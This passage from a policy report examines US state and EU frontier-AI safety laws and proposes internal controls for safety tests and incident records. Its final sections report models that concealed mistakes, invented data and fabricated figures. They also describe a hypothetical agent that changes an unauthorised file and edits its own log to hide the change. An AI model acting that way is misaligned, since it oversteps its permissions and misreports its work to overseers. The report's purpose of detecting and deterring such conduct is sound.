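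| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### A duty to describe governance

Each state law lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This is the closest the California and New York laws come to requiring internal controls.

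The developer chooses the practices. All three states penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so if the framework says that two people will check every figure in a system card against the logs, the developer must do that. If it says only that a committee will oversee implementation, the developer could publish a card that nobody had compared with the logs and still be following its framework. The more exactly a company describes its checks, the more ways the attorney general has to show that it broke its framework. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because its framework was specific enough for outsiders to argue about.

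New York's wording is somewhat more demanding. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" each one. Kodama and Chen think New York demands more detail, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical.

The answer may come from the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law. According to Morrison Foerster, the office has broad power to make rules and may add reporting or publication requirements. The department already requires banks and insurers to file a yearly statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by the chief executive and the head of information security. It could try to require similar statements from AI developers without a new statute. A developer might well object that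 the power to require more reporting does not extend to dictating how a company checks its reports.

### What New York and California dropped

None of the three states' laws requires a developer to keep its test logs, even those that support what it publishes. The retention rules require the developer to keep, for five years, any text it has redacted from a published document.

New York came close to closing this gap. The original RAISE Act required developers to record the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a model. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that the records had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and that developers had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The governor reportedly signed this version in December 2025 on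 the understanding that lawmakers would pass her changes in the new year, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

For the credentials test described earlier, such a file would need to include at least the model version, the 100 scenarios, the tools and time limits, and the graders' instructions. An outsider who repeated the test from that file might have seen the same crashes and asked why the published rate left them out. The duty applied only "when reasonably possible", and instructions for repeating a test are of little use to someone without access to the model. But the file would have given a later investigator a starting point. The 2026 amendment repealed the entire article without a similar replacement.

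The original act's list of safety incidents also included the critical failure of "technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review, so a company might have had to report a breakdown in its own controls. New York now uses California's narrower definition, which leaves out such failures.

Lawmakers in New York and California removed audit requirements from their bills. New York's RAISE Act called for independent audits of compliance when it was introduced in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*, and a July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.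 SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

### The Illinois audit, read closely

Illinois restored the audit requirement. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls".

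The act does not define or explain "internal controls", a term that appears only in one item on the list of what the report must contain. An auditor could take it to mean the checks on a system card's accuracy, the restrictions on who can copy model weights, or everything the company does to carry out its framework, and auditing each of these would be a very different job.

The act's one hint is that the assessment must include the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation", but the sentence contains nothing that "such" could refer to. The passage closely resembles one in SB 1047, under which auditors would have looked at the senior staff responsible for ensuring compliance, so it probably means roughly the same thing. At the least, an auditor should ask whether the head of safety can actually stop a release.

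The act also names no standard for judging the controls. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these cover how auditors plan, gather evidence and stay independent, not what good controls look like. In a financial audit, management chooses a recognised control framework, usually COSO's, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to apply the same one. An Illinois auditor could adapt COSO, borrow from ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI systems) or write a checklist. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same developer without breaking a rule. The act does not require auditors to conclude whether controls are effective, or to report material weaknesses as such.

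Illinois law requires an auditor to assess a developer's controls but does not require management to assess them too. Listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, which means documenting what the controls are, who performs them and what evidence they leave. If an AI developer has never documented its controls, the auditor may have to reconstruct them from interviews. The lead auditor must sign the report, but no executive has to sign anything about the controls.

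A bad assessment is not in itself a violation. The act penalises a developer that fails to have the audit done, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited statement. A company whose controls were rated poor could publish the report with redactions and change nothing. Publication within 30 days would bring some pressure from customers and journalists, and the attorney general could later cite the report to show that the company knew about the problem. The state may not see the full report, because the act entitles the attorney general and the emergency management agency only to a redacted copy.

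### Whether the Illinois audit reaches incident reports

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. Section 10 requires a framework, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and it bans false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, and whistleblower protections are in section 20. On a plain reading, the auditor need not check whether the developer reported an incident or met the 72-hour deadline.

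An auditor can partly get around this in two ways. First, a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed that description. Second, the assessment of internal controls is not expressly limited to section 10, and a thorough auditor might decide that it includes the controls that bring incidents to the reporting team. In neither case does the auditor have to compare the developer's incident records with the reports it sent to the state.

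Section 17 of the act is evidence for a broader reading of the audit requirement. It lets developers comply by following a federal law instead, provided that law requires independent audits of "critical safety incident reporting" with requirements at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. That condition makes most sense if Illinois already requires such audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations generally. A court could use section 17 to infer what the legislature intended, but the operative text uses the words "this Section", and a developer that wants a narrow audit will rely on them. An amendment replacing "Section" with "Act" would remove the ambiguity.

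### False statements and good faith

All three states ban false statements in nearly the same words. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make one about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies wherever the company makes the statement, so it could cover an interview or a blog post as well as a system card.

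The exception protects a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer's system card says the model used forbidden credentials in about 2 per cent of runs, but investigating the crashes would have led to an estimate of 7.8 per cent. If the executive who approved the card sincerely believed the lower figure, the statement was made in good faith. Whether it was reasonable depends on how the company arrived at the figure. The developer has a decent defence if a reviewer compared the number of runs started with the number graded, investigated the sixty missing runs and made an honest mistake about their cause, but a much weaker one if nobody made that comparison.

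This gives developers a reason to have internal controls even where no law mentions them. It also gives them a reason to be careful about what they write down, because records that could support a company's defence can also be used against it if it was careless. These laws do not require developers to keep the logs behind a figure, and an attorney general who suspects that the figure is false will struggle to prove it if the logs are gone. Private citizens cannot sue instead under the New York and Illinois acts, which allow only the attorney general to bring a case.

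Omissions are harder to penalize than false statements. If one route to a model has no filter, a report stating that filters cover every route is misleading, but a report that never mentions that route may not be, unless something else in it implies full coverage. According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act expressly covered omissions but punished developers for false or misleading documents only if they acted knowingly. The 2026 version removed both the coverage of omissions and the knowledge requirement. Developers can therefore be penalized under it for unreasonable mistakes that the original would have excused, but they may escape penalties for deliberate omissions that the original would have covered.

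### What the European rules add

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can formally ask a developer for documents or information, and can fine one that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The word "incomplete" covers omissions, and the provision has no separate good-faith exception. This fine applies only to answers given to the Commission, so a misleading sentence in a public system card does not trigger it unless the developer repeats the claim in such an answer.

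The potential fines are far larger than in the United States. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be €600 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

The code of practice also covers a company's internal organisation in more detail than any of the state laws. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for managing it, and for assuring the board or a similar body that the processes work. Where appropriate, an internal audit unit "or equivalent" supports that assurance. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. In COSO's terms, these commitments belong to the control environment and monitoring. Signatories are also expected to review their framework at least yearly, including any cases in which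 they failed to follow it. This review is the closest thing in any of the four regimes to an assessment by management.

The European arrangement also requires fuller incident reports than the states do. The states require a date, a reason and a short statement, while the European requirements listed by Kodama and Chen include a root-cause analysis, the chain of events and corrective measures, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A developer could hardly write such a report without a decent audit trail. The arrangement's weakness is its flexibility, since many commitments apply only "as appropriate" and each signatory first judges for itself what is appropriate.

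### Securities law and the SolarWinds ruling

Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have legal duties about their controls and their public statements. Among the largest AI developers, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private at the start of 2026. A private company takes on these duties only when it offers shares to the public or otherwise has to register them. The ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales, so an AI company that lies to its venture investors about safety can already be liable.

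Three sets of rules could in principle apply to a listed developer's safety claims. The fraud rules prohibit false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. The second set requires disclosure controls, but only over information that the company must include in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and system cards are not such filings. The third, from 1977, requires a system of "internal accounting controls" that gives reasonable assurance, among other things, that people access company assets only with management's authorisation.

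The SEC tried to apply the requirements for internal accounting controls to computer security. Russian hackers had planted malicious code in software made by SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of its customers, including US government agencies. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023. It argued that the company's source code and networks were assets, so weak passwords and loose access rights were failures of internal accounting controls. In June 2024, the SEC settled a case with the printing company R.R. Donnelley on a similar theory for about $2.1 million, but a settlement sets no precedent.

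In *SEC v. SolarWinds Corp.* (2024), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the argument that "internal accounting controls" include cybersecurity controls. Based on the words around the phrase, he read it as covering only controls over a company's financial accounting, which network security is not part of, even though it is important to a business. On the same reasoning, a listed AI developer does not breach this rule by failing to secure its model weights or by losing its test logs.

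The judge also dismissed the claim about disclosure controls. SolarWinds had a system for passing serious incidents up to executives, but staff misjudged two incidents. He held that such errors do not by themselves show that the system was inadequate. A listed developer could make the same defence if its staff once failed to pass on a warning about escaping agents. That defence would be less convincing if the company had no procedure for passing on warnings, or if the failures kept happening.

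The judge allowed only one part of the case to proceed, the fraud claim over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, and this part matters most for safety reports. The statement described strong passwords and tight access controls, while internal messages described much weaker security. The judge allowed the claim even though SolarWinds had written the statement for customers and never filed it with the SEC. A system card is a similar document because it is public, technical and aimed mainly at people other than investors. The judge dismissed the claims over vaguer statements in press releases and blog posts, considering them too general for an investor to rely on.

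The ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it, because the SEC dropped the remaining case in November 2025. Even when read broadly, securities law protects investors. If Google understated how much one model could help a terrorist, the error might matter greatly to the public while barely affecting the value of Alphabet's shares.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would extend the Illinois audit to the whole country. Its text is dated July 2026. The bill is not law, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

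The bill copies much of the Illinois audit requirement, including the "detailed assessment" of internal controls, and also leaves the term undefined. It corrects the stray phrase about senior staff by identifying them as the people responsible for implementing the framework. Auditors would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. But the audit covers only compliance with the developer's framework, so it would cover transparency reports and incident reports only as far as the framework deals with them.

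Other provisions are stricter than those in state laws. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how little a developer could promise. Unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. Each day of a continuing violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a report that stayed wrong for 30 days could cost the developer up to $30 million.

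The false-statement rule is narrower, applying only to transparency reports and only when the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. The bill adds the states' good-faith exception, but this has little effect because a company can rarely tell a knowing falsehood in good faith. More importantly, a rule that punishes only knowing falsehoods gives a developer little reason to check its figures. The executive who approved "about 2 per cent" without asking about the crashes would not have broken this rule.

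The largest companies, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire licensed verifiers. Those verifiers would report any "material weakness", an accounting term the bill doesn't define. In accounting it means a flaw in the controls over reporting, but in the bill it means a flaw in how the company reduces catastrophic risk. A developer with sound safeguards but chaotic records might therefore have no material weakness under the bill. However, the bill requires both developer and verifier to keep the materials supporting each assessment for at least five years, which is more than any of the three states requires.

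### California's AB 1

California may move sooner. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would turn SB 53 into a stricter law called the ASSURE Act. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author and the state's attorney general is one of its sponsors. The text could change considerably, because the legislative session doesn't begin in earnest until 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

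The bill addresses several of the gaps in SB 53. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it would make incidents like those of summer 2026 reportable within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Embedded evaluators assigned by the state would monitor large developers, and California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to disclose information about an incident. The bill would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz notes that it lowers the training threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and defines a large developer by research spending of more than $100 million a year instead of by revenue, which would include a well-funded company with almost no sales.

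Bauer-Kahan's summary lists no duty to maintain internal controls or have them assessed, but the shorter deadlines would make controls more necessary. A company with 24 hours to report instead of 15 days can't spend a week finding out who knew what, so it needs to have decided beforehand who watches the logs, whom they call and who can send the report.

Congress could override some of these requirements. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If it passed in that form before 2028, the audit Illinois requires might never take place.

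## Controls over safety testing

The laws and bills described so far mostly let developers decide how to check their own safety tests. The easiest way to see which checks are useful is to follow one test from start to finish.

A developer tests how often its new model can break into a set of practice computer systems without human help. The model makes 500 attempts. It succeeds in 90 and fails in 350, and the other 60 end early because the test software crashes. Under its framework, the developer must add safeguards before release if the success rate is 20 per cent or more, and adding them would take two months.

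In a test of 500 runs, for example, 90 might succeed and 60 crash. If staff count the crashes as failures, the success rate is 90 out of 500, or 18.0 per cent, and the release can go ahead. If they exclude the crashes, the rate is 90 out of 440, or 20.5 per cent, and the release has to wait. An engineer could honestly defend either figure. Crashes belong in the count if a real attacker's software would crash just as often, but not if a fault in the developer's own servers caused them. If the team picks a method after seeing both results, however, nobody can tell whether it chose the method on its merits or for the result.

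### Before the first attempt

The first control is a protocol, a written plan that staff finish and date before the test begins. It specifies the tasks, the tools and time limits, the definition of success, the treatment of crashes and the threshold. It also sets the number of attempts, because otherwise a team could stop when the success rate happens to be low.

The protocol also has to specify whether staff will compare the threshold with the measured rate or with the upper end of its margin of error. With 500 independent attempts, a measured rate of 18.0 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the true rate could plausibly be 21.4 per cent. A cautious developer would compare that upper figure with the 20 per cent threshold. The model would then need 83 or fewer successes to stay below the threshold, and with 90 it would exceed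 it however staff counted the crashed attempts. If the developer compares only the measured rate, the release decision depends entirely on how staff count the 60 crashed attempts.

Someone outside the test team should hold a dated copy of the protocol, so that the team cannot rewrite it later without anyone noticing.

The second control is to confirm that the company tested the model it is releasing. Software can compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from the file that holds the model's weights. The fingerprint changes if even one number in the file changes. Staff record it at the start of the test and compare it with the released model's fingerprint. They also need to record the model's standing instructions, filters, tools and settings, which can all affect the result. If anything differs, the developer should repeat the test or write down why the difference doesn't matter, and someone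 other than the product manager should approve that reason.

Sometimes staff test a different version of a model on purpose. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used a version of Claude Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards in a virology trial. This can be good practice because safeguards may hide what a model can do, but the published report has to make clear which version produced the result.

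### During the runs

Scheduling software should number every attempt before it starts, so that crashes leave visible gaps. The logs should go to storage where testers can add records but cannot change or delete them. The logs should include the servers' error messages and the model's commands, because staff need both to work out why an attempt crashed.

A rule for excluding attempts is useful only if two people applying it separately would exclude the same ones. "Exclude invalid runs" is too vague for that. A better rule would be to exclude an attempt and repeat it once if the server's error record shows a hardware fault. Whoever applies the rule should not know the running total.

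Repeating the crashed attempts is often better than arguing about how to count them. In the example, the model reaches the 20 per cent threshold if at least ten of the 60 repeats succeed. If the crashes had nothing to do with the model, there is about an 80 per cent chance of this happening, so counting them as failures would probably have let through a model that belonged above the threshold. The limit of one repeat stops the team from repeating attempts until it likes the result.

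As in the credentials test, staff should check whether the crashes follow a pattern. If the software tended to crash just as the model was getting into a system, the true rate could be as high as 150 out of 500, or 30 per cent.

Few tests go exactly to plan, so the team also needs a log of deviations. Each entry should give the change, the reason, who approved it and whether that person had seen any results. The last item matters most, because a later reader has little reason to be suspicious if the head of testing extends a time limit before anyone has scored an attempt, but will want a very good explanation if the rate is already 19.8 per cent.

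### From the logs to the published figure

Someone outside the test team should recalculate the test result from the raw logs, using their own code, before seeing the team's answer. Checking the team's spreadsheet is quicker but tends to repeat its mistakes. They should also grade a sample of attempts by hand, in case the scoring program is wrong.

Next, the developer should be able to trace every figure in the system card to a particular set of logs, model version, scoring program and protocol. Tracing would have caught the mismatch between grading and scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Full tracing takes time, and clinical researchers have long argued over how much of this checking is worth doing. A developer could reasonably trace every figure that bears on a threshold and only a sample of the rest.

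The executive who signs off needs to see both rates, the deviations, and any objections from the person who recalculated the result. A signature collected an hour before launch adds little, so the executive also needs enough time to read this material and the authority to delay the release.

Finally, the developer keeps the protocol, logs, scoring code and weights. Without the weights, nobody can repeat the test. The retention period in New York's original RAISE Act, which is as long as the model is deployed plus five years, is a sensible minimum. Storing 500 transcripts costs almost nothing, but securing them may not be cheap, since the 90 successful ones contain working attack methods.

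### Which controls prevent a late choice

Several of these controls would not stop the team from choosing 18.0 per cent after seeing the results. An outsider who recalculates the rate will confirm that 90 out of 500 is 18.0 per cent and that 90 out of 440 is 20.5 per cent. Both figures also trace to the same logs. The executive might object, but only if told that there are two figures. Good archives would let an investigator discover the choice a year later, but by then the model would have been on sale for a long time.

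A crash rule in a protocol that the team cannot backdate removes the team's choice over how to count crashed runs. Complete logging protects that rule, because otherwise the team could get around it by deleting attempts before anyone counted them. The deviation log also protects it by exposing any change that someone later tries to present as a clarification.

Protocols will sometimes fail to cover what goes wrong, particularly with a new kind of test. The developer's safest fallback is then to publish both figures and act on the less favourable one. In the example, the company could lose two months this way because of a software fault. But it could also fix the fault and rerun all 500 attempts under an amended protocol, which might take only a few days.

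A developer can still choose a lenient rule in advance. If every protocol counts crashes as failures, the developer will get the lower figure each time without breaking any rule. If the developer publishes the rule, outsiders can at least object to it.

### Good Laboratory Practice

Toxicology laboratories have worked under most of these controls for more than four decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its Good Laboratory Practice regulations (21 CFR Part 58) in December 1978. They apply to laboratory safety studies, mostly on animals, that companies submit when seeking approval for drugs, food additives and similar products.

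The FDA wrote the rules after its inspectors found serious faults at several laboratories in the 1970s. The worst case was Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois company that at its peak did more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 an FDA pathologist, Adrian Gross, began investigating one of its rat studies because the results seemed too clean. The laboratory's records used the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which meant that a rat's body was too decomposed to examine. Investigators also found that staff had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. Regulators later judged that most of the laboratory's studies they reviewed were invalid, and in 1983 a federal jury convicted three of its former executives.

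Like the 60 crashed attempts, the decomposed rats were a form of missing data. A reader of the finished report could not tell how many there had been or what had happened to them.

The regulations deal with this mainly by making particular people responsible for particular records. Each study has a study director, one named scientist who is the "single point of study control" and is responsible for the conduct of the study, the analysis and the report. The director must sign and date every change to the study's written protocol and give the reason. Staff must record data promptly and may correct an entry only in a way that leaves the original readable.

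A quality assurance unit checks this work and, for any given study, must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people running that study. The unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, inspects work in progress and reports problems to the study director and to management. It also compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement in the report listing its inspections.

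The laboratory then archives the protocol, raw data, specimens and final report, usually for two to five years. FDA inspectors may enter the laboratory at reasonable times and inspect and copy its records. If a laboratory refuses inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The FDA can also disqualify a laboratory for serious violations.

Inspectors do not routinely see the quality assurance unit's own findings. This exemption encourages the unit to write down problems frankly. A similar exemption for internal reviewers at AI companies could make them more candid, but it would also hide some of the information a regulator most wants.

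### How far the laboratory rules fit AI

| Laboratory rule | Counterpart in AI testing | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed protocol and amendments | Test plan with a fixed threshold and crash rule | Good for tests that decide a release, poor for open-ended exploration |
| Study director | One named person answerable for each test | Good |
| Quality assurance unit | Reviewers outside the test and product teams | Good, but they have to work much faster |
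| Master schedule | Register of every test, including abandoned ones | Good |
| Identity and purity of each batch | Fingerprint of the weights, plus settings and filters | Good, though models change more often than chemicals |
| Archive of data and specimens | Logs, scoring code and weights | Good, with tight security |
| Inspection and rejection of studies | Inspection by a regulator | Weak, because the state laws require no approval before release |

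The master schedule addresses selective reporting, which no check on a single test can detect. A developer might run five versions of a hacking test and publish only the one with the lowest score, and every figure in that report could be correct. A register that staff fill in before each test starts would show the other four versions.

Speed is a harder problem. A cancer study in rats takes about two years, so a quality assurance unit has time to visit. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before using it internally lasted 24 hours, according to Delaney and colleagues, and included checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Human inspectors could do little in that time unless software had already matched the model version, counted the attempts and flagged the gaps.

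Some AI testing is also meant to be unplanned. In red teaming, experts try whatever they think might make a model misbehave, and a strict protocol would make them less effective. The FDA's rules do not cover basic exploratory studies, and a rule for AI could make the same distinction. Red teamers would log what they did but could follow any lead they liked. A developer that wanted to state how often a problem occurs would have to measure that in a separate test with a protocol.

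The largest gap is legal. The FDA's power to reject a study matters because a company cannot sell a new drug without approval. California, New York and Illinois do not approve models before release, so they would need some other penalty for missing records, such as a fine, or a presumption that a figure is unreliable if the developer cannot produce the logs.

Following the laboratory rules also does not make a test valid. Toxicologists have standard methods for many of their studies, while AI developers are still inventing theirs.

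### What recent proposals ask for

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern what developers should report rather than how they should check their reports. These proposals complement the controls above, because a detailed report gives a reviewer more to compare with the records.

Public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls for outside auditors to use procedures that others can trace and, where feasible, repeat. It also proposes that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Developers could treat test results the same way, so that the figure of 18.0 per cent would lapse once engineers retrained the model or gave it better tools.

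Delaney and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for reports on models that developers use internally. They call for a technical annex with the full method of every evaluation, including the prompts, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). For the hacking test, the annex would show specialists whether a success meant full control of a system or only a guessed password. It would explain how crashes were handled only if the developer considered that part of the scoring criteria, so a standard template should list it explicitly.

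They also want each report to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. In the example, the developer would have to disclose that another reasonable way of counting puts the model over the threshold. Developers would also have to explain omissions, because readers cannot otherwise distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the work. The paper cites METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

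Under the proposal, developers that survey their staff about how much a model speeds up research should pay attention to the wording of questions, the choice of respondents and the time people spend on each answer. METR's criticism of Anthropic's 16-person survey shows why these details matter. If new evidence seriously undermines the case for using a model internally, the developer would have 14 days to send the regulator a full update.

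The complete annex is mainly for regulators and auditors, because publishing all of it would be unwise. Prompts from a biological weapons test might help an attacker, and a future model that had read the test questions might score differently for that reason alone. Delaney and colleagues would let developers redact the public version to protect intellectual property or public safety, and they say developers should also consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

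Chemical and biological tests already have a reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It grew out of a checklist that one of its co-authors had written to analyse earlier test reports, and it was designed to be rigorous but practical for companies to use. A reviewer gives a model report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest. Reed and colleagues' *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which recommendations developers would struggle to follow.

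A standard like this makes reports easier to compare and makes vague ones look bad. But like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, it measures only what developers disclose, so a report could get full marks even if nobody had recalculated any of its scores. The standard also does not cover hacking tests like the one in the example, leaving them to a future counterpart.

### What developers say they do

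OpenAI has published the most about its internal checks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the usual chain of approval. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are the people who most want a product to succeed, can accept or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced stricter guidelines built around safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational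 north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The training team writes a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run.

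The single veto improves on a system in which leadership can simply reject advice, because anyone who wants to force a weak case through has to persuade every reviewer. The dissent report also goes further than the counterarguments that Delaney and colleagues propose, because someone other than the author writes it. Its value will depend on who that person reports to, since a dissenter who needs the head of the training team's support for their next promotion will find it hard to call the run unsafe.

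Several of the other guidelines match controls in the hacking example. OpenAI says it should store transcripts of training, evaluations and internal agent use in a form that nobody can alter. Auditors should have enough access to verify the safety case, and a newly discovered flaw that may invalidate the case should trigger a plan to pause the affected runs. Senior leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take the case seriously but could also tempt them to play down problems.

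By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a broader system. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, which suggests that it does not examine all of them.

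These are a company's descriptions of its own procedures, and in September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. The procedures also apply more to decisions about training and release than to the figures in a system card. A safety case that relied on the 18.0 per cent figure could get through a dissent report and three possible vetoes unless someone asked about the crashes.

### When AI agents write the records

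AI agents now produce some test records. They can write the test software, run the attempts, grade them and draft the summary. Charnock and colleagues count model evaluations among the sensitive tasks that developers may give to their internal models, and want companies to disclose which of these tasks the models perform.

An agent's account of its own work is not always true. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models set out to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. Another model made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. The reports do not show that any agent falsified a safety test, but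 a model that behaves this way might fill in 60 missing results with plausible numbers.

Separation of duties has to cover AI agents as well as people. The model under test should not grade its own attempts or write the only record of them. Ordinary software should record each command and its result as they happen, and an agent's summary should be labeled as a summary. An agent that runs the test should not have permission to change the logs, the scoring program or the list of exclusions.

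A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second reviewer because it may miss the same errors. Two independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss about one in a hundred, but two copies that miss the same errors will still miss about one in ten. Different models that share training data may also miss some of the same errors. For the recalculation, a short program that a person has read may be safer than another agent, since adding up successes is a simple task.

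People still have to read some of the raw transcripts. They should choose the sample at random, or have fixed software choose it, because an agent that selects its own examples can leave out unfavorable ones. Charnock and colleagues also ask developers to disclose what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how. The same figure for changes to test and scoring code would help a regulator judge how much of a safety result people have checked.

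The laboratory regulations require a laboratory that collects data automatically to identify, at the time of entry, the individual responsible for entering the data. This rule adapts well to agents, for which the record would need the model version, its instructions and the name of the employee who answers for the agent's work. These records would also help when an agent later proves unreliable. OpenAI's September guidelines call for a way to find every later use of a misaligned model's output, including in data generation and grading, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). With such records, a developer that lost confidence in a grader could list every score the grader had produced and recalculate those that appeared in a published report.

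Agents can also strengthen the checks, as Mythos 5 did when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In the hacking test, an agent could read all 500 logs overnight and list the crashes that look suspicious for a human reviewer to investigate.

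## Controls over incident records

Developers can write a plan before they run a safety test, but incidents come without warning. The people who notice one may not know at first whether it is a software fault or a model acting against its instructions. By the time anyone asks whether the law requires a report, staff have already made several decisions about what to record and whom to tell.

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its internal software. During ordinary work, not a test, the agent changes a file it had no permission to touch, then edits its own activity log to hide the change. Under New York's law, this deception could count as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even though it injured nobody.

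### From the alarm to the log

An activity log that an agent has edited can look normal, so the developer needs a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as the server's own list of file changes, to detect the edit. An alarm can compare the two records and go off when they differ. A broken alarm is as silent as a working one on a day without incidents, so staff should also trigger a harmless fake event every day and check that the alarm responds. They also need a list of every system where agents run, showing which ones have alarms.

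The alarm should open the log entry automatically, because a busy or embarrassed engineer may repair the file without logging the incident. The entry needs a number, the time, the model version and a link to the raw evidence.

The log can reveal deleted or altered entries by using the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a model's weights. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone deletes or alters entry 412, entry 413 no longer matches. An administrator with full access could recalculate all the later fingerprints to hide a change. The company can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, once a day. Staff then correct mistakes by adding new entries rather than changing old ones. Someone should also compare the number of alarms with the number of entries, because the fingerprints can't reveal an event that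 was never logged.

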